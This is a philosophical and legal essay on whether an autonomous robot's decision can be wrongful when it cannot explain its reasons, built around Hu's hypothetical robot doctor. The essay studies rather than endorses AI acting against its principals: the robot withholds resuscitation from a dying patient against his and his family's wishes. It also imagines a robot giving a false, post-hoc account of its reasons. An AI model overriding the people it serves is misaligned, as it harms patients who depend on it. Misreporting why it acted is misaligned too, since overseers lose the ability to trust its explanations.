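# Can a robot's decision be judged wrongful when it cannot give its reasons?

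## What does it mean to ask for a machine's reasons?

When someone does harm, the people judging the act usually ask them why they did it. A machine that acts without a person directing each step can also do harm, but it may have no answer. Whether anyone can then call its act wrongful is a question for moral philosophy and criminal law. It also depends on how people assign blame and how much anyone can find out about the inside of an AI system.

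In *Robot Criminal Liability Revisited*, the legal scholar Ying Hu (2018) imagines a robot doctor whose algorithms weigh the costs and benefits of each procedure to maximise the benefit to its patients. One patient, John, is dying. He and his family want the robot to resuscitate him, but it deliberately does not. It has calculated that resuscitation would give John a 0.1% chance of living another week, and that he would suffer a great deal in the meantime. If he dies, his organs could save at least three other people. The robot concludes that withholding treatment does more good than harm. The family are furious, and Hu asks whether they have any grounds for accusing the robot of criminal negligence or even murder.

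Hu compares robots with products, animals, corporations and humans to address the legal question. The comparison also matters to the question of reasons, because people ask a human why she did something and ask a corporation's officers why it did something, but they have a faulty product examined.

Readers of the story have an advantage that John's family might well lack, since Hu tells them how the robot reasoned. Take that account away, along with the word "deliberately". What remains is a dying man, a machine beside his bed, and a resuscitation that did not happen. An onlooker could still suppose any of these:

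- A sensor had died, so no signal of John's collapse reached the part of the system that starts resuscitation.
- The robot misread a chart and took John for another patient, who had refused resuscitation.
- It acted out of something like mercy, setting the pain against a tiny chance of one more week.
- It wanted the organs for the three other people.
- It was saving the hospital the cost of a week's intensive care.

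John dies under all five suppositions, but most people would want to know which one is true before judging the robot or the hospital that installed it.

### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

Philosophers of action distinguish two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is the consideration an agent acted on. A justifying reason, more often called a "normative reason" in the philosophical literature, is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not the agent acted on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a justifying reason for it. If the minister is corrupt and introduces the tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, the company's profit is her motivating reason. The robot doctor could be in a similar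 position. The pain that resuscitation would have caused John may count in favour of withholding it, even if the robot withheld it to save money.

A justifying reason need not be decisive. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass somebody is a reason not to. What one ought to do depends on whether either reason defeats the other. Hu's robot counts the pain, the extra week and the organs, but not John's own wishes. Someone who saw only the outcome could not tell whether the robot had ignored those wishes or had considered them and found them outweighed. Some philosophers would reject this kind of weighing. On a view associated with McDowell, certain moral reasons, such as the fact that an act would take an innocent life, "silence" opposing considerations rather than merely outweigh them.

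Motivating reasons can also be false. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful, but she has not. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, and the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. Similarly, if the robot with the misread chart acted on any consideration at all, it acted on John's refusal of resuscitation, but John never refused.

A complete record of what the robot had registered would not establish its reasons either. A person can see two reasons for vacuuming the house early in the morning, that she will have no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, and act on only one of them. Likewise, a robot could have data about John's pain, the waiting list for organs and the hospital's budget, all supporting the same decision, and the record would not show which of these it acted on.

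A reason explanation cites the considerations the agent took to favour the act, while a causal explanation cites what produced the behaviour, such as a broken sensor or a heavily weighted input. For the dead sensor, only a causal explanation is available, and it describes a malfunction, meaning behaviour that occurs because part of the system did not work as its makers intended. But the behaviour of the robot that acted for the organs also has a causal explanation, in terms of currents and stored numbers. An engineer who reports that "the figure for organ demand carried a large weight in the output" has given a cause. Concluding that "the robot took three lives to matter more than John's last week" requires a further step, and much of the disagreement about machine reasons is about whether that step is justified.

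### Wrongful acts and blameworthy agents

An act is wrongful if it breaks a moral or legal standard without justification. An agent is blameworthy for an act if it is fitting to blame that agent for it. An example from Judith Thomson, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why we need both words. You come home and flip the light switch, and by an extraordinary coincidence this sets off a flash in your neighbour's house that burns her badly. Thomson accepts that you ought not to have flipped the switch. Many people resist this, since you could not have foreseen the harm. One proposal is to judge the act twice, once by all the facts and once by what you knew, and to base culpability on the second judgment. The robot with the misread chart can likewise be judged by what John had in fact asked for or by what the robot had on file.

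People also speak of blame where nobody has done wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) mentions blaming Hurricane Hugo for the destruction of Charleston's harbour, or a cat for knocking over a vase, and sets this sense aside as a remark about causes. "Responsibility" is similarly ambiguous. The encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes moral responsibility, causal responsibility, and responsibility in the sense of a duty, such as a lawyer's duty to a client. A hospital engineer who calls the robot "responsible" for John's death may mean only that the robot caused it.

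The family's fury does not settle the question, because judging someone blameworthy is different from blaming them. A criminal may recognise that his partner's scheme is wrong but feel only admiration for how well he carries it out. The philosopher Hanna Pickard has argued that people also sometimes blame a person who they know does not deserve it. Philosophers disagree about what blame responds to. T. M. Scanlon holds that it responds to the meaning of someone's action and not to whether the action was permissible, which gives motives a role in blame that they might not have in a verdict of wrongdoing.

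John's family might want someone to be answerable for his death, or accountable for it. A person is answerable for an act if others can legitimately demand their reasons for it, and accountable if they are a fitting target of blame or sanction. A human doctor who withheld resuscitation would be answerable to John's family whatever her reasons were, but if they turned out to be good, she might owe the family nothing further. When the robot makes the decision, it is unclear whom the family should ask for reasons. If the robot's autonomy seems to leave nobody who can fairly be held responsible for John's death, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

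### Why a learned system may have no account to give

"Robot" here means any machine or software agent that acts without step-by-step supervision. Hu's doctor stands at a bedside, but a program could bring about the same death by cancelling treatment orders in a hospital's records. Both count as robots because no human approved the particular decision.

In older software, a programmer wrote the rules. If such a program withheld treatment whenever the chance of survival fell below 1%, someone could find the line that contained the rule and ask its author about it. Developers of a learned system instead give it a very large number of examples or trial runs and let a training procedure adjust its internal numbers, often many millions of them, until the outputs score well. Nobody writes a rule about pain or organs. Whatever the system has learned about pain is spread across a great many numbers,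 each of which may also affect unrelated decisions. An engineer can print out every number and still have no answer that John's family could use. The system itself may not be able to explain its decision either, since training rewarded it for its decisions and did not necessarily give it a way to trace how it reached them.

Such a system is opaque, meaning an observer can see its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. Alaieri and Vellino, information-systems researchers at the University of Ottawa, argue that ethical decision-making requires decisions that one can explain with reasons, and that people will trust autonomous robots only if they know which ethical principles the robots apply and that the robots apply them deterministically and predictably. Explainability and predictability are separate demands, since an opaque system can still be predictable. A hospital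 might learn from experience that its robot never resuscitates a patient whose chances are below one in a hundred, and predict its behaviour perfectly, without knowing whether the robot does this to spare patients suffering or to save money.

### Three ways of being unable to give reasons

"The robot cannot give its reasons" can describe three quite different machines.

One kind of machine that cannot give its reasons has them but lacks the means to express them. Its makers gave it sensors, arms and perhaps an alarm bell, but no channel for reporting that it had weighed John's pain against the last week of his life. Animals and young children are a partial comparison. Some philosophers think they act for reasons even though they lack the concepts to represent what they do as good, and a dog that acts for a reason cannot state it. There is a fact about why such a machine acted, but the missing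 channel makes it hard to discover.

A robot may be unable to give its reasons because it has none. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on a radio but sees nothing good about turning it on. The disposition causes his movement, yet he seems not to be acting for a reason. Similarly, a robot might withhold resuscitation simply because certain inputs trigger that output. How many robots are like this depends on what counts as a reason. Donald Davidson and many after him hold that an agent who acts for a reason must see something in favour of the act. Critics reply with cases such as a person who smashes an "uncooperative" household appliance in a rage while recognising that there is nothing good about doing so. On a looser definition, any information that changes a system's output counts as its reason, so most working robots have many reasons.

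Sceptics about machines tend to hold the stricter view. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* names Purves, Jenkins and Strawser among those who think that robots can only follow pre-programmed rules and cannot appreciate reasons. The article replies that this picture of AI is outdated, citing AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that learned to play the board game Go better than any human. This is a good answer to the claim about pre-programmed rules but a weaker one to the claim about appreciating reasons, because a program could learn to find winning moves without taking anything to count in their favour.

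The remaining machine can talk. When asked about John, it replies fluently that it wanted to spare him pain, but the hospital's budget actually determined its decision. A system's own statement of why it acted is a self-report, which includes any reasoning it writes out before acting. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually determined the decision. It is post-hoc if the system, or a separate tool, produces it after the decision. A post-hoc explanation may still be faithful, and reasoning written beforehand may have had no influence on the decision. A system trained on human text produces its statement about sparing John pain as it produces any other output, so the statement's resemblance to a doctor's reason is weak evidence that the robot acted for that reason.

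An observer at the bedside cannot tell a silent robot that has reasons from a silent robot that has none, and a robot that offers explanations looks better than either. The three cases call for different responses. A better interface might be enough for a robot that has reasons but cannot express them. If a robot does offer explanations, someone needs to check them against its internal workings. Neither measure would reveal reasons in a robot that had none.

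### Knowing of a wrong and there being one

Asking whether an unexplained decision can be wrongful therefore raises two questions. The first is whether anybody can tell that the robot did wrong if nobody can learn why it acted. The second is whether the decision was wrongful at all.

Imagine two hospitals in which a robot let a patient like John die. In the first, the robot withheld treatment to save money, and a fire then destroyed the only record of its reasoning. The family lost their evidence, but the fire did not change what the robot had done or why. In the second, the records survive, but nothing in the process that produced the robot's decision corresponds to mercy, greed or concern for the three other patients, so investigators with unlimited time and access would find no motive. If wrongfulness depends on motive, the first family will have trouble proving the wrong, and the second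 may have no wrong to prove. If it does not depend on motive, both families could perhaps get their verdict from the fact that a patient asked for treatment and the machine withheld it.

The distinction affects how to read a condition for criminal liability that Hu (2019) later set in *Robot Criminals*. The robot must be capable of "making, acting on, and communicating the reasons behind its moral decisions". The handbook chapter *Robot Criminal Liability* (2024) describes this as the ability to form, act on and explain such decisions. A robot that had reasons but could not communicate them would meet the first two parts of the condition and fail the third. The condition might require communication so that a court can find out why the robot acted, or because something that cannot explain itself is not the kind of thing that can commit a wrong.

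## Why might silence about reasons block a verdict of wrongdoing?

Hu is not opposed to treating robots as criminals. In *Robot Criminals* she argues that courts should be able to convict some of them, and a robot's inability to give its reasons is one of the things that would rule it out. She sets three conditions for criminal liability:

- The robot has algorithms that make moral decisions.
- It can communicate those decisions to humans.
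- It acts without immediate human supervision.

The conditions make sense given her two aims for a conviction. One is censure, or officially condemning conduct as wrong, which a court could in principle do without imposing a prison sentence or a fine. The other is to ease the emotional harm that a robot's victims may suffer.

A court can censure a robot only for a decision the robot made, and robots with moral algorithms do make decisions that a court could condemn. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, describe a South Korean woman whose robot vacuum cleaner sucked up her hair while she napped on the floor, apparently because it mistook the hair for dust. The machine did not weigh her comfort against a clean floor, so a court that accused it of falling below society's moral standards would be condemning a decision the machine never made. The robot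 doctor in Hu's story did weigh advantages and disadvantages before it let John die, and a court could say that it weighed them badly. According to Tatjana Hörnle (2024), in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, a criminal verdict reassures victims that somebody wronged them, and that they did not merely make a mistake or have bad luck. The woman did merely have bad luck or a faulty vacuum cleaner, but John's family think that something worse happened to him.

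If a consultant had to approve each of the robot's decisions and had approved this one, the family would have a human decision to condemn, and convicting the robot might look like a way of protecting the consultant. Without immediate supervision, the robot acts on its own decision. Monthly reviews of its records would not be immediate supervision, because there could still have been nobody watching when John collapsed. On Hu's view, manufacturers, trainers and owners keep whatever criminal liability they have. But she thinks it possible that none of them is sufficiently at fault for a particular wrong, in which case a court that could not censure the robot would have nobody to censure.

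A robot's ability to communicate helps with both aims. A court needs to know what it is condemning, and a family who learn only that the robot did not treat John may get little comfort from a verdict. Hu also expects that convicting robots would sometimes help to identify culpable humans. A robot that could report that the hospital's managers had told it to put the budget first would presumably help the police more than a silent one.

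### One act, several possible reasons

The argument for requiring communication is easiest to see with a human example. On a hot day, a passer-by smashes the window of a parked car. There is a dog on the back seat and a laptop beside it. A police officer who arrives before he reaches in cannot tell a rescue from a theft by looking at the glass, so she asks him what he is doing. Hu is concerned with robots that could not answer her. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

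1. A robot may do the same act for any of several reasons.
2. Some of those reasons would make the act reprehensible and others would not.
3. So anyone judging whether the robot did wrong must know which reason it acted on.
4. If the robot cannot communicate its reasons, nobody can tell which one it acted on.
5. So if the robot cannot communicate its reasons, nobody can judge whether it did wrong.

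John's death fits the pattern, since someone might accept mercy as the robot's reason and be appalled to learn that it was saving money.

Hu states her conclusion a little more cautiously. Without communication, she writes, it is "difficult, if not impossible" to determine whether a wrong occurred. This is a claim about evidence, because it can only be difficult to find out whether a wrong occurred if there is a fact to find out. If she had meant that a silent robot can do no wrong, the answer would always be no, and determining it would be easy. Her wording therefore fits the hospital that lost its records in a fire, not the one whose robot had no motive to discover. John's family could say they did not know whether the robot had wronged him, but the hospital could not conclude that it hadn't just because the robot was silent.

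But a shortage of evidence does not usually exempt anyone from the criminal law. If the man at the car refuses to explain himself, he is still the kind of being a court can convict, and it may well do so if a witness saw him reach for the laptop. Without a witness, the court may acquit him, but nobody concludes that people who stay silent are incapable of crime. Hu makes communication a condition on what kind of robot can be criminally liable. To derive that condition from a point about evidence, she needs a further premise, perhaps that the criminal law should cover only kinds of agent whose wrongs courts can regularly identify.

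That premise is reasonable. If courts could almost never tell why a certain class of machine acted, convicting one would be a guess, and it is hard to see how a guess could censure anything or comfort anyone. The premise is also a practical one, since its force depends on how poor the other evidence is. A court might need a machine's own account to judge one model but not another.

The condition makes it possible for a court to learn the robot's reason from the robot, but does not guarantee it. A robot that can communicate its reasons would meet the condition, yet it may fail to give them when it matters, or may give false ones. John's family would then be no better informed.

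### The tiger and the M'Naghten test

The conditions discussed so far require only that a robot have reasons and communicate them. Hu's account of wrongful action is more demanding. She points out that a tiger may intend to harm the person it attacks, but it does no wrong because it doesn't understand that attacking people is wrong. Harm and an intention to cause it are therefore not enough. To describe the understanding that the tiger lacks, Hu uses a test that English judges devised for defendants who plead insanity.

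In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten shot and killed Edward Drummond, private secretary to the prime minister, Robert Peel. The jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity. The verdict caused an uproar, and the House of Lords asked the judges to state the law. They answered that a defendant has a defence if, because of a disease of the mind, he did not know what he was doing or did not know that it was wrong. The second half of this rule is relevant to the tiger, which may know that it is biting someone without knowing that it is wrong.

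A robot could accurately report its reasons and still fail this test. The robot doctor might keep a log in plain English, with an entry for John that reads: "Resuscitation withheld. Expected benefit to three organ recipients exceeds expected benefit to patient." If the entry is true and states what actually determined the decision, the court has the robot's reason and the problem of evidence is solved. But the system might still not represent letting a man die against his wishes as either wrong or permissible. Similarly, a tiger that acts from hunger does no wrong, even if a perfect interpreter could tell us its reason.

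Knowing that an act is wrong is harder to define for a robot than for a person. English courts have read "wrong" in the M'Naghten rule as "against the law", while some courts elsewhere have read it as morally wrong. On the legal reading, a robot might meet the test if it could match its conduct to the right section of a criminal code. On the moral reading, it needs moral standards, which Hu's first condition seems to supply.

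Moral algorithms may not be enough, though. John's doctor did the right thing by the only standard it had. A machine that always picks the option its algorithm ranks highest will never knowingly do wrong by that ranking, however terrible its choices look to everyone else. Human defendants do not usually escape a verdict of wrongdoing this way, because someone who kills out of conviction generally knows that other people and the law condemn it. A robot would similarly need to represent what society demands alongside its own ranking, so that it could register a conflict between the two. Hu would hold robots to the minimum moral standards that society requires of them, which suggests that a robot would need to know those standards.

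The tiger and the insane defendant also differ. Lawyers usually treat insanity as an excuse, so the killing was wrongful but the killer is not blameworthy. The tiger's attack is not even wrongful, because no moral or legal standard applies to tigers. If the robot doctor could not know that its act was wrong, the M'Naghten test alone does not settle whether it wronged John but his family cannot fittingly blame it, or whether it did not wrong him at all.

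### Demanding less of the robot, or more

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy requires less. Hörnle cites his *When Robots Kill* (2013) for the argument that the two basic categories of criminal law, *actus reus* (the prohibited conduct) and *mens rea* (the mental element, such as intention or knowledge), could apply to robots. Hallevy holds that a robot need only fulfil the elements of an offence to be criminally liable, and that morality is not a condition of liability. A prosecutor using this argument in John's case would try to show that the robot had a duty to treat him, that it failed to do so, and that it had registered that he would die. It would not matter whether the robot acted out of mercy or to save money. Its silence would still make the case harder to prove, because the prosecutor must show what it registered, but the hospital's records are more likely to contain evidence of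 that than of a motive.

Hu's tiger is a good objection to Hallevy's view. A tiger that means to kill and does kill seems to supply both conduct and intention. Hallevy could reply that legal systems choose whom their criminal laws address and have chosen to leave tigers out, though European courts once put animals on trial. But he would then need a reason for applying criminal law to robots and not to tigers, and the ability to know that an act is wrong is an obvious candidate. Still, Hallevy is right that a conviction does not require the offender to share the law's morality, since courts regularly convict people who see nothing immoral in what they did.

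Gless and colleagues think that the robots of 2016 could not be culpable. They test robot liability mainly against German criminal law, reasoning that if it can fit there it can fit anywhere. They first question whether a robot acts. A self-driving car may "decide" not to stop at a junction because it has learned that it has the right of way. The car acts if an act is any movement that another agent has not conclusively determined, but not if an act requires an agent that sets its own goals.

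Blame is the greater obstacle. In 1952 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that adults may be blamed for breaking the law because they can choose right over wrong. Gless and colleagues deny that robots have this capacity for moral self-determination. Drawing on Locke and Kant, they add that a responsible person is conscious of her past and her freedom, and that a robot is conscious of neither. Hu would presumably call this too human-centred, since she argues that robots are much more plausible moral agents on a less human-centric account of moral agency.

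Some German theorists explain culpability without relying on free will. They hold that blaming an offender restores the community's trust in the law he broke, and that this makes sense only if he could call that law into question. Gless and colleagues argue that robots fail this test as well, because an entity without a conscience cannot take part in a dialogue about ethics or respond to reproach. This comes closer to Hu's concern with communication, but it requires the robot to take in criticism as well as give reasons. On this view, a robot doctor that gave the court a full and true account of John's death would still not be culpable.

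A court also could not easily punish a robot. A robot has no property, so its owner would pay any fine. As long as the robot has no will to live, destroying it would resemble the death penalty only to a human observer.

Gless and colleagues expect that some of this could change. Engineers might give robots a system of "merits" and "demerits" for their decisions, and a robot that could recognise its own actions as undesirable could then be open to blame. A score alone seems insufficient, though. Developers already train many systems with numerical rewards and penalties, and nobody thinks a chess program that has learned to avoid a losing move can be blamed for having once played it. Their remark about dialogue also needs updating, because conversational systems now discuss ethical questions fluently and reply to criticism. But the German theory requires self-reflection, which a system may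 lack even if it can do both.

Hörnle's position is closer to Hu's. She gives little weight to the objection that robot liability would break with the traditional focus on human agency and personal guilt, since criminal law has adapted before. She thinks deterrence transfers poorly to robots, because it works on people who know a rule but are tempted to break it. Censure might transfer better. It could be enough for a robot to understand what those around it call right and wrong, and why, and to adapt its behaviour accordingly. She does not think it must also know what it feels like to be hurt.

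This gives the communication condition a second justification, which does not depend on a shortage of evidence. Hörnle distinguishes advanced robots from animals, young children and people with severe mental illness, whom courts do not hold criminally liable, because advanced robots can respond and change their future decisions. If she is right, discovering a robot's reason by other means would not make up for its silence, because the court would still have nobody to address. She leaves open whether the public would accept a trial that ended in words alone or regard it as a travesty.

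One can also accept that punishing robots is coherent and still reject it. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch build a theoretical case for it by analogy with corporate liability and with strict liability, which does not require proof of a guilty mind. They grant that it could deter wrongdoing and have expressive benefits, but conclude that its drawbacks and the radical legal changes it would require make it unjustified. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with expanded civil liability.

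### From "communicate" to "explain"

In Hu's list of three conditions, the robot must communicate its decisions. In the summary of the same article it must communicate its reasons, and in the summary of her 2024 chapter, *Robot Criminal Liability*, it must "explain" its decisions. The two summaries are otherwise so similar that she may have meant the same thing in both.

"Communicate" and "explain" are different tests, though. A robot that announces "I have decided not to resuscitate this patient" has communicated a decision, but Hu's argument requires the reason. "Explain" rules out the bare announcement and suggests that a listener should be able to understand the answer. In another respect it is looser, because a causal explanation is also an explanation. For the argument to work, "explain" has to mean giving a faithful reason explanation.

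Even on that reading, two of the premises can be disputed. One is that whether the robot did wrong depends on its reason. Anyone who thinks refusing John was wrong whatever the motive can reach a verdict without hearing from the robot. The argument then covers only acts that a good enough reason could have justified.

The other assumption is that only the robot can supply its reason. The police officer at the car could have learned a good deal from a witness or from the man's search history. Similarly, investigators can examine a robot's records and its past decisions in similar cases, and engineers can inspect its internal workings. If this evidence reveals why the robot acted, its silence matters much less. The M'Naghten requirement would still apply, however, because even if everybody knows the robot's reason, the robot may be unable to know that acting on it was wrong.

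## Can an act be wrong whatever the reasons behind it?

Hu assumes that a robot's reason for acting determines whether it did wrong. Philosophers dispute the same assumption about humans, and criminal lawyers have argued over a version of it since 1850.

### Permissible acts and bad motives

Judith Thomson, who devised the light-switch example, also describes a doctor who dislikes one of her patients. The patient is dying in great pain and wants the only drug that will relieve it, though it will also kill him. The doctor gives it to him, delighted to be rid of him. Thomson agrees that the doctor has a serious moral fault but denies that this makes giving the drug impermissible. If it did, the patient would have to lie in pain until a kinder doctor came on duty.

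T. M. Scanlon builds a general account on cases like this in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* (2000), and returns to the subject in his book *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He holds that a moral principle identifies the considerations that count decisively for or against an act. People use principles beforehand to decide what to do and afterwards to criticise how somebody decided. Suppose a man breaks a promise for profit. A critic may say afterwards that he was wrong to treat profit as a good enough reason. But if the man had asked beforehand why he shouldn't break it, "because you would be doing it for the money" would have been an odd answer. The right answer was that he had promised, since the promise made the act wrong. His greed only shows the mistake in his reasoning.

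One of Scanlon's cases is close to John's. A hospital patient will die without a drug, and five others need organs. Everyone Scanlon has asked agrees that the staff may not withhold the drug so that the five can have the patient's organs. Yet the staff may let him die if five people with the same disease need the drug and he would use up the whole supply. Scanlon's explanation is that the hospital has a duty to treat him, and that other patients' need for the drug is an exception to the duty while their need for his organs is not. This explanation doesn't rely on the idea that the staff intend his death when they want his organs and merely foresee it when the drug is scarce, so applying it doesn't require knowing what the doctors intend.

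John's family could likewise judge the act by his medical condition and what he had asked for. If the chance of one more week was too small to require treatment, withholding it was permissible, even if the robot withheld it to get his organs. But if John's own wish was decisive, withholding treatment was wrong, even if the robot acted out of mercy.

On this view, an agent's reasons still affect what the act means and how much blame the agent deserves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon thinks that blaming someone means judging that their action has impaired their relationship with others, and changing one's attitudes towards them accordingly. R. Jay Wallace objects that this "leaves the blame out of blame" because it omits anger. But he treats blame as an emotional response to ill will, so he too would need to know something about the doctor's attitude before blaming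 her.

### Double effect and the two bombers

Defenders of the doctrine of double effect think that intentions help determine what is permissible. In Joseph Mangan's 1949 version, which Ezio Di Nucci quotes, a person may do something that has both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold. The act must be good or indifferent in itself. The person must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one. Finally, there must be a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

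The standard example is a pair of wartime pilots. In Michael Bratman's version, part of which appears in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, a terror bomber attacks a school so that the children's deaths will demoralise the enemy. A tactical bomber attacks a munitions plant, knowing that the blast will kill the children in the school next door. Both raids kill the children and weaken the enemy equally, but many people think that only the raid on the plant could be permissible. According to the doctrine of double effect, the difference is that the terror bomber needs the children to die, while the tactical bomber's plan would work just as well if they all survived.

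Scanlon, adapting an example of Thomson's, replies by imagining a commander who describes a raid to the prime minister. The raid would destroy a plant and kill some civilians, and the deaths would probably also weaken public support for the war. If he asked her whether the raid was permissible, she would want to know whether the plant was a military target, whether he had taken precautions, and whether the deaths were proportionate to the plant's importance. She would not say that the answer depended on his intentions. A raid that does nothing but kill civilians is impermissible because civilians are not a military target.

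Double effect also seems to give the wrong answer in some cases. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will hit one. Most people think diverting it is permissible. In Thomson's "Loop" version, the side track curves back towards the five, who survive only because the one person's body stops the trolley. Diverting it still seems permissible to many people, although hitting the one now appears to be the means of saving the five. Frances Kamm questions whether the person at the switch must intend the collision even in this version.

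Defenders of double effect can say that the prime minister's questions are compatible with their view. Karol Wołk argues that Scanlon attacks an absolutist version of the doctrine, in which permissibility depends solely on intention. In Mangan's version, intention is one of several conditions, and the prime minister is asking about others. Defenders can also ask why killing civilians should not count as a military objective if it would end the war just as quickly. To answer, Scanlon has to explain why some benefits justify killing and others do not, and he admits his explanation is incomplete.

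The example of the two bomber pilots is weaker evidence than it looks. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, points out that the usual story leaves out much about the pilots' circumstances and psychology, so if people judge the two differently, it may be because of details they have filled in themselves. But the case against intention isn't conclusive either. Anton Markoc, in his doctoral thesis, rejects several arguments for ignoring intention, including the argument that it is odd to consult one's own intentions. He concludes that the best evidence that intentions are irrelevant is that nobody has shown that they matter.

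If double effect is correct, John's family need to know whether the robot intended his death or only foresaw it. A robot that withheld treatment to get his organs needed him to die, so it would fail the test. If the robot was trying to save money, it needed only to avoid treating him, and would have saved just as much had he lived. The objection to that robot would be that money is too slight a reason for letting someone die, which has little to do with whether it intended his death.

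### Wrongs with a state of mind in the definition

Some wrongs seem to include a reason by definition, which makes them harder for Scanlon's approach. He distinguishes two senses of "intention" that help sort them. In the wide sense, a person intentionally does whatever she realises she is doing. In the narrow sense, her intention is whatever she took to count in favour of the act.

A liar says what she believes to be false, usually in order to deceive. Her statement is a lie whether she is protecting a friend or robbing a pensioner, so an observer has to know what she believed but not why she wanted to deceive anyone. To judge that someone attempted a crime, an observer usually has to know what the person was trying to do. A gunman who fires at his rival and misses has hurt nobody, and the bullet in the wall could equally have come from a warning shot. The shot is attempted murder because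 he was trying to kill his rival.

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. British judges have held that this doesn't depend on the discriminator's motive, although the word "because" suggests that it does. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mr James, who was 61, had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The council wanted to help pensioners and had nothing against men. The House of Lords still held that it had discriminated, because Mr James would have got in free if he had been a woman.

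Scanlon accepts that intentions can make acts wrong. If you tell a close friend about your plans to run for office while she secretly intends to run for the same post, she acts wrongly by letting you go on. But Scanlon thinks her intention matters only indirectly, because you would not have confided in her if you had known about it, and the basic wrong is letting someone confide on a false assumption. One could extend this account to liars, whose listeners assume they are sincere, and to employers, whose applicants assume their sex will not count against them. Scanlon does not claim that intentions never matter in their own right, and he thinks it unclear whether any general argument could show that they never do.

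### Justified without knowing it

Criminal lawyers discuss the reverse situation, in which there is a good reason for an act but the person doing it doesn't know that. George Dadson was a constable guarding a copse against wood thieves. He saw a man named Waters leaving with stolen wood, shouted at him to stop, and shot him in the leg when he ran. Officers could lawfully shoot an escaping felon, but stealing wood was normally a lesser crime. Waters's previous convictions made this theft a felony, but Dadson did not know that. In *R v Dadson* (1850), the judges upheld Dadson's conviction for the shooting because he had not known of the felony when he fired.

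Paul Robinson favours a "deeds" theory of justification. As *Testing Competing Theories* defines it, conduct is justified if it avoids a greater harm, and people would happily tolerate such conduct again in similar circumstances. On the rival "reasons" theory, the defence depends on the person's reason for acting. Robinson (1996) argues in *Competing Theories of Justification* that the deeds theory makes it clearer to the public what the law allows and forbids. If officers may shoot escaping felons, and Waters was one, then the rule allowed what Dadson did.

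George Fletcher took the other side in a 1975 reply to Robinson, and John Gardner defends a demanding version of that position in *Justifications and Reasons*. Gardner holds that an act is justified only if there was a good enough reason for it and the agent acted for that reason. Knowing about the reason is not enough, so if Dadson had known about the convictions but fired because he hated Waters, he would still have had no justification.

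Gardner argues that a justification does not cancel the reasons against an act. In *Dadson*, the bullet wound in Waters's leg remains a reason against shooting him even if the shooting was justified. On Gardner's view, an act is justified only if the agent acted for a reason that the reasons against it did not defeat, so a reason that played no part in the decision cannot justify the act. Glanville Williams objected to *Dadson* because criminal law governs conduct, not purity of intention. Gardner replies that the agent's reason need not be pure. It can be banal, as long as the law accepts it, and the agent need not act on every available reason.

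He also limits the requirement to cases in which there is something to justify. In *R v Deller* (1952), Deller sold a car after assuring the buyer that nobody else had a claim on it. He thought this was false because he had used the car as security for a loan. But the loan document was apparently void, which made the statement true, and the court quashed his conviction. Although Deller had meant to deceive, he had made no false statement that needed justifying, so his reasons were irrelevant.

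Peter Westen (2018), in *Unwitting Justification*, doubts that criminal law theorists can document a real example of unwitting justification other than *Dadson*, so they invent examples. In one, Jill shoots Earl dead in a restaurant because she dislikes his nose, unaware that he is about to murder someone and that killing him is the only way to stop it. Westen, who finds Robinson's position compelling, argues that Jill is guilty of attempted murder even if her deed was justified, because she believed she was killing without justification. Both sides would therefore punish Jill, but they disagree about which crime she committed. A court following Robinson could clear her of murder without knowing what she was thinking, but would need to know that to convict her of attempted murder.

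Robots might make such cases less rare. A learned system can respond to a feature that accompanies the good reason, such as a shadow that tends to appear when people are in the road. It would then repeatedly do the right thing without detecting what made it right. Philosophers still disagree about such cases. James Edwards (2023), in *Justification and Motivation*, notes that those who think one must act for the right reason disagree about which reasons count, and that Andrew Simester has criticised Gardner's answer.

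### Four robot acts

The table shows whether someone could judge each of four acts without knowing why the robot did it. "Facts decide" is Scanlon's view of ordinary cases.

| Act | Facts decide | Double effect | Deeds theory | Reasons theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor treats a patient who has refused | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless facts existed that could justify it |
| A hiring system rejects a woman | Not if the charge is direct discrimination | Same | Same | Same |
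| A care robot says something false | Only with evidence of what it took to be true, if the charge is lying | Same | Same | Same, and its motive matters if the lie prevented harm |
| A vehicle hits one person and spares five | Yes | Often, from the layout of the road | Yes | Not if the five were in danger |

Suppose a robot doctor resuscitates a competent woman who had refused resuscitation in writing. It may have acted out of respect for life or to improve the ward's survival figures. On Scanlon's approach, her refusal plausibly makes the act wrong in either case. A defender of double effect can also reject the act without considering the robot's intention, because the doctrine requires an act to be acceptable in itself, and forcing treatment on someone is not. Robinson's and Gardner's legal theories disagree only if something could have justified the treatment. If a judge had authorised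 it without the robot's knowledge, Robinson could call it justified, but on Gardner's view it was not, because the robot could not have acted on an order it did not know about.

With the hiring system, we can learn very little from the outcome alone, because an employer with one vacancy may turn down many good applicants. If the woman complains of direct discrimination, every theory requires us to know the ground of the decision, because without it nobody can say what the system did. A defender of double effect might also ask whether excluding women was the aim or a by-product. But *James* suggests that a causal explanation could be enough. If the system would have accepted the same application from a man, it discriminated, even if it has no motivating reasons. A charge of indirect discrimination requires even less, since it concerns a rule or practice that puts one group at a disadvantage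 without adequate justification.

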